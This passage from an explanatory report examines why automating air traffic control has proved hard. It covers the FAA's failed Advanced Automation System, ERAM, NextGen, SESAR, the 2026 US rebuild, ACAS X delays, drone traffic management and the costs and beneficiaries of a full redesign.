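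Airlines also have little reason to buy new equipment early. Suppose it costs an airline $100,000 per aircraft and would save it $200,000 if every other aircraft had it too. When only 10% of the others have it, the saving is about $20,000, so the airline waits. Buying doesn't pay off until half the others have the equipment, although everyone would gain if they all bought it together. Governments usually solve this by requiring the equipment and giving owners years to comply. In 2010, the FAA issued a rule that gave owners until 2020 to equip most aircraft with ADS-B Out, which broadcasts an aircraft's position.

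NATS wrote in its 2020 blog post that if the UK had a fully autonomous system and the providers around it did not, the interface would be "more than a bit tricky". A controller in France can phone a colleague in England to ask for an aircraft to cross the boundary at a different height. If the English sector were automated, its software would have to handle that conversation, or the French would have to change their equipment to suit the British system.

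### The Advanced Automation System

The FAA tried to replace nearly everything at once in the 1980s. Its Advanced Automation System (AAS) was meant to provide new computers and workstations for en-route centres, TRACONs and towers, and to let the agency merge more than 200 en-route and terminal facilities into 23. The FAA paid about $700 million for IBM and Hughes to spend four years on competing designs, and IBM won the main contract in 1988.

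The plan included automatic clearances. *Advanced Automation System* (Li, 1994), GAO testimony to Congress, describes a component called Automated En Route Air Traffic Control (AERA) that would use flight plans to detect conflicts and work out solutions, so that airlines could fly more direct routes. An early version would at first only detect conflicts and later help resolve them. An "introductory" version would follow in 1999 and a fully automated one in 2000.

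According to that testimony, a government study expected AERA and its new computers to save airlines more than $1 billion over three years, but the introductory version could bring users the same benefits as the fully automated one. Taking the final decision away from the controller would therefore have gained the airlines nothing. The FAA put AERA's cost at about $240 million, only 4% of the $5.9 billion it then expected to spend on AAS. Most of the AAS money was for the equipment that AERA would run on, which is why the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) describes AAS as mainly a programme to modernise equipment, despite its name.

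The FAA never reached the fully automated version. According to GAO testimony in *Air Traffic Control* (Dillingham, 1998), the project's estimated cost rose from $2.5 billion in 1983 to $4.8 billion in 1988 and as much as $7.6 billion in 1994. Over the same period, the completion date moved from 1996 to as late as 2003. The FAA broke up the project in 1994.

| Part of AAS | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
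| Peripheral Adapter Module Replacement Item | Connect en-route computers to radars and other outside systems | Working at all en-route centres by 1993 |
| Initial Sector Suite System | New workstations for en-route centres | Scaled back in 1994 and renamed Display System Replacement |
| Terminal Advanced Automation System | New workstations for TRACONs | Cancelled in 1994; the FAA bought a simpler system called STARS |
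| Tower Control Computer Complex | New workstations for towers | Scaled back in 1994, cancelled in 1997 |
| Area Control Computer Complex | New main computers for en-route centres, and AERA | Cancelled in 1994 |

By then the FAA had spent about $2.6 billion. The GAO calculated that $1.1 billion of this had bought equipment and software that later projects could use, and that the other $1.5 billion was wasted.

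### Bad management or impossible technology?

Poor management caused much of the trouble. Li blamed a plan that was too ambitious from the start, weak oversight of IBM's software work, and the FAA's failure to decide what it wanted. Years into the contract, the agency still had not settled on a format for the electronic flight strips that would replace controllers' paper records. GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1991) reported 63 changes to the contract, which had added about $242 million to its estimated cost. When the FAA gave up most of the planned mergers in 1993, redesigning the terminal workstations was expected to cost another $100 million. Some people who wanted a separate air traffic control corporation blamed tight budgets and federal purchasing rules instead. The GAO rejected this, since Congress had provided about $2.6 billion of the $2.9 billion requested and had cut funding mainly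 because the project was in trouble.

Developers could not meet some of the requirements for the new system at a tolerable price. The original specification allowed it to malfunction for no more than 3 seconds a year, compared with 2 hours for the equipment then in use. It had to recover from failures without losing data. It was also supposed to keep running while engineers upgraded its software, which raised the same problem as replacing the old system while it was in use. In 1994 the FAA was still considering solutions to that problem, at an estimated cost of $350 million. IBM had to rewrite so much code that the FAA's task force put the rate of change at about 100%, and nearly 2,100 trouble reports were open in March 1994.

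Events over the next few years help separate the two causes, though only roughly. The FAA relaxed the limit on malfunctions for the scaled-back workstations to 5 minutes a year and kept paper flight strips, because electronic ones had proved too difficult and expensive. In March 1998 the project was on budget and on schedule. The easier specification must have helped, but the FAA had also tightened its oversight. STARS had the easier specification too and was still running late. Its programmers were producing 130 lines of code per month of work instead of the planned 240, and controllers who reviewed the design raised 98 concerns, including a menu that covered aircraft positions.

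AAS is weak evidence that air traffic control can't be automated, though it is often cited as proof, because nobody ever ran AERA on live traffic to see whether a computer could keep aircraft apart. The stronger lesson is that an automated controller depends on the computers, screens and data links beneath it, which the FAA could not replace on the scale it had planned. The conflict prediction tool that en-route controllers use today grew out of the AERA research.

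### ERAM, NextGen and SESAR

The FAA eventually replaced the main computers at its en-route centres with a system called ERAM (En Route Automation Modernization). It finished in 2015 instead of 2010 as planned, at least $330 million over the original budget of about $2.1 billion. At the first sites, the software sometimes attached flight data to the wrong aircraft. ERAM's problems also affected the cost and schedule of other projects, so it was included in a list of management challenges at the Department of Transportation. Still, ERAM works, and the FAA installed it without closing a centre. Its goal was narrower than that of AAS, because controllers would keep doing much the same job with better computers.

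NextGen, which began in 2003, was broader, covering satellite-based tracking, datalink, new routes and better weather information at an estimated cost of $36 billion. In 2025, as the programme was winding up, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that it had delivered about 16% of its expected benefits and called it "delayed, over budget, and less transformational" than planned, according to AVweb's *NextGen Program Falls Significantly Short Report Finds*. In an earlier audit, the inspector general's office blamed optimistic assumptions and trouble carrying out the plans, and found that the FAA's forecast of the total benefits had fallen by more than $100 billion. AIN (2025) reports that the office had issued 50 reports on NextGen and related programmes since 2006, with more than 200 recommendations for managing them better.

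SESAR's job is harder in one respect because Europe has dozens of air navigation service providers, each with its own equipment and its own government. The EU ordered airliners flying above 28,500 feet to carry datalink by February 2015, then postponed the deadline to February 2020 after too many connections dropped. In 2019 the European Court of Auditors found that the EU's rules for coordinated upgrades were useful, but that most of its subsidies for them were unnecessary. SESAR has produced research and many local improvements, but its roadmap still places Europe at level 0 in 2030.

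### The American rebuild at the end of 2026

The current American effort, the Brand New Air Traffic Control System, started in May 2025. FAA's *Brand New Air Traffic Control System (BNATCS) Fact Sheet* promises the whole system by the end of 2028 and lists automation among its five parts. According to GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026), however, the first phase, due in December 2028, replaces radios, radars, networks and weather equipment, among other things. New automation to track aircraft and optimise traffic belongs to a second phase, which needs about $10.2 billion more and has no start or end date.

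Congress has provided $12.5 billion, most of it for the first phase. The FAA had replaced 2,560 of 5,170 old copper connections with fibre by May 2026. Progress on radar was much slower. *FAA Radar System Upgrade Schedule Slips Two Months* (Aviation Week, 2026) reported that 1.6% of installations were complete and that the finish had moved to September 2028. Peraton, which coordinates the work, won its $1.5 billion contract at the end of 2025. Eight months later, officials were thinking of reducing its role, according to *FAA Reportedly Frustrated With ATC Overhaul Contractor* (Ryan, 2026).

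The GAO's main complaint, similar to its testimony on AAS, is that the FAA has no reliable estimate of the total cost and has 11,389 separate project schedules instead of a single one. Several teams may therefore arrive at the same facility without anyone having coordinated their work to limit disruption to controllers. The Department of Transportation only partly agreed with the GAO's recommendations to fix this.

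November's ground stop showed how old and new equipment can interfere with each other. The router that flooded the network was of a type that connects the network's old and new parts. ABC News' *FAA leader to face Congress* (2026) reports that technicians had installed these devices at least 68 times before without trouble. By the formula for clean records, 68 successes show only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 23. This one failure disturbed signals at most of the en-route centres because they share the network.

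The price also keeps changing. In 2025 the Department of Transportation said it needed $20 billion beyond the first $12.5 billion. ABC News' *Duffy asked for $50B for air traffic control after ground stop* (2026) reports that Bedford told Congress in September 2026 that about $10 billion more would be enough, and that Duffy asked for $30 billion later that month. On the evening of the ground stop, Duffy raised the request to $50 billion without giving a breakdown. Several leading lawmakers doubted that Congress would approve that much. These figures may cover different things, since only about $10 billion of the $30 billion was for the digital systems, but outsiders can't tell without a full cost estimate.

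### Ten years for one box

ACAS X ought to be an easy upgrade. Engineers have already validated the airliner version. It works alongside TCAS and helps avoid collisions with any aircraft that has a suitable transponder, so an airline can benefit from buying it even if few others have.

Senator Ted Budd asked Bedford about the system's progress at a Senate hearing on 19 May 2026, including the versions for helicopters and for use on approach. Bedford said that the FAA was ready to finalise the technical standards, but that writing a rule to require the system would take three to four years and that "ultimately we're talking about a decade long implementation" (*Would You Talk A Little Bit About FAA's SMART Program?*, transcript). He could have meant ten years in all, ending around 2036, or ten years after the rule, ending around 2040. Eno Center for Transportation's *Administrator Bedford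 Updates Senate Commerce on Post DCA-Crash Safety Improvements* (2026) interprets it as ten years in all.

Bedford blamed the FAA for part of the delay. Its staff had told him they never gave manufacturers a clear sign that there would be a market for ACAS X, so the industry installed TCAS II, the current version of TCAS. He thought ACAS X would have been the better tool. For now, he would rather use tablet computers to show pilots the positions that nearby aircraft broadcast, which he said could happen within two years. Starting with tablets is sensible because they could prevent some collisions much sooner, but it also makes ACAS X harder to justify, since pilots will already have part of the benefit.

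An automated controller would need reliable datalink on nearly every aircraft, new procedures for crews and new computers on the ground, not just one new box in each cockpit. Much of the benefit to each operator would also depend on other operators equipping their aircraft. The ten years ACAS X took is therefore a low estimate for a redesign that relies on new onboard equipment. A program that used the radios and datalink already fitted could enter service faster, but it would still have the limits of voice communication.

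### Starting from nothing with drones

Small delivery drones had no existing traffic control system to replace. They normally fly below 400 feet, where controllers separate aircraft only near airports. NASA and the FAA could therefore plan drone traffic management without voice radio or sectors.

Before take-off, an operator's software reserves the blocks of air the drone will fly through and the times it will be in them. It shares these reservations over the internet with other operators' software. If a block overlaps one that another operator has reserved, the software picks another route or time. During the flight, it warns the other operators if the drone strays. As long as every drone stays inside its own blocks, nobody has to give an instruction, so the method is close to ensured separation. It wastes a lot of space, but that hardly matters at today's traffic levels.

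In July 2024 the FAA authorised two companies, Wing and Zipline, to fly delivery drones beyond their operators' sight in the same airspace around Dallas, using services of this kind. In August 2025 it proposed a general rule for such flights, which would also create a process for approving the companies that supply the traffic services. European rules for designated drone airspace, called U-space, have applied since January 2023, although each country decides where to create it. Zipline had made a million deliveries worldwide by 2024, but most were in Africa, where its drones seldom had to share the sky with another company's, so there is much less experience of several companies sharing airspace.

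Three conditions made this easier than automating a sector. Every user was new, so regulators could make the software a condition of flying, and every pair of drones is equipped from the first day. A drone in trouble can usually hover, land or turn back. And nobody is on board, so a failure rate intolerable for airliners may be acceptable. In October 2025 two Amazon drones flew into the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, one after the other, and nobody died. Drones running copies of the same program can repeat each other's mistakes, as the second drone did here.

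Even drone traffic management has to deal with some mixed equipage, because helicopters, crop-spraying aircraft and light aeroplanes also fly low. Some of them do not broadcast a position, and their pilots do not reserve blocks of air, so drones have to detect them and give way. Drone traffic management is good evidence that automated separation can work among machines that all follow the same rules, but much weaker evidence that it can work in a sector where a 40-year-old Cessna might appear.

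### Would a complete redesign be cheaper?

On the night of the ground stop, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said that a "patchwork" of upgrades may have overwhelmed the older equipment, and that the country needed somebody to build a whole new system. "Nickel and diming it together does not work," he said (Livingston, 2026, *Trump administration ups ante on aviation funds after ground stop*).

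The case for replacing the whole system at once has some merit, because old equipment is expensive to keep. By Dillingham's count, delays to AAS and its successors forced the FAA to spend about $655 million on stopgaps. In 2024 the FAA classed 105 of its 138 systems as unsustainable or potentially unsustainable. According to its fact sheet, delays caused by equipment in 2025 were about 300% above the 2010 to 2024 average. But AAS was an attempt to replace the whole system, and what reached controllers was the patchwork that followed, first simpler workstations and later ERAM. The current rebuild can't show which approach is better either, since nobody has produced a full estimate of its cost.

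Whether a redesign is worth the money also differs from one group to another. The government buys the ground equipment, largely with taxes on tickets and fuel, and aircraft owners buy the equipment on board. Airlines gain most from shorter routes and fewer delays. A private pilot who rarely enters busy airspace might pay for a datalink radio and gain almost nothing. Richardson (2026), in *Aviation groups urge Congress to fund FAA's $30 billion request*, reports that dozens of aviation groups asked Congress in November 2026 for at least $30 billion in federal money. Their support shows that they expect to benefit, but not that they would pay for a redesign themselves.

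The saving in labour is the benefit that only full automation could deliver. If a controller costs $200,000 a year, including benefits, the FAA's 13,164 controllers cost about $2.6 billion a year. Replacing all of them would repay the $10.2 billion second phase in about four years, while replacing a tenth of them would take 39 years. The comparison is crude, because much of that money would go on computers the FAA needs anyway, and it leaves out testing and new equipment on aircraft. But it shows why partial automation is hard to justify by staff savings alone, and why a system that still needs people on duty for exceptions may never repay its cost that way. On past modernisation, Scovel (2014), then the Department of Transportation's inspector general, told Congress that the FAA's costs had risen significantly without any appreciable increase in controllers' productivity.

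Those who would lose from a redesign can also slow it. American controllers may not legally strike, but their union bargains over working conditions and has allies in Congress. At the May hearing, Senator Tammy Duckworth cited both the union and Duffy when she said that AI cannot replace controllers. In much of Europe controllers can strike, and a walkout in one country delays flights that only pass over it. Resistance can also improve a system. The controllers who objected to STARS delayed it further, but they also kept a menu from hiding aircraft on screen. A neighbouring provider can hold up a redesign without objecting to it, simply by keeping its current equipment.
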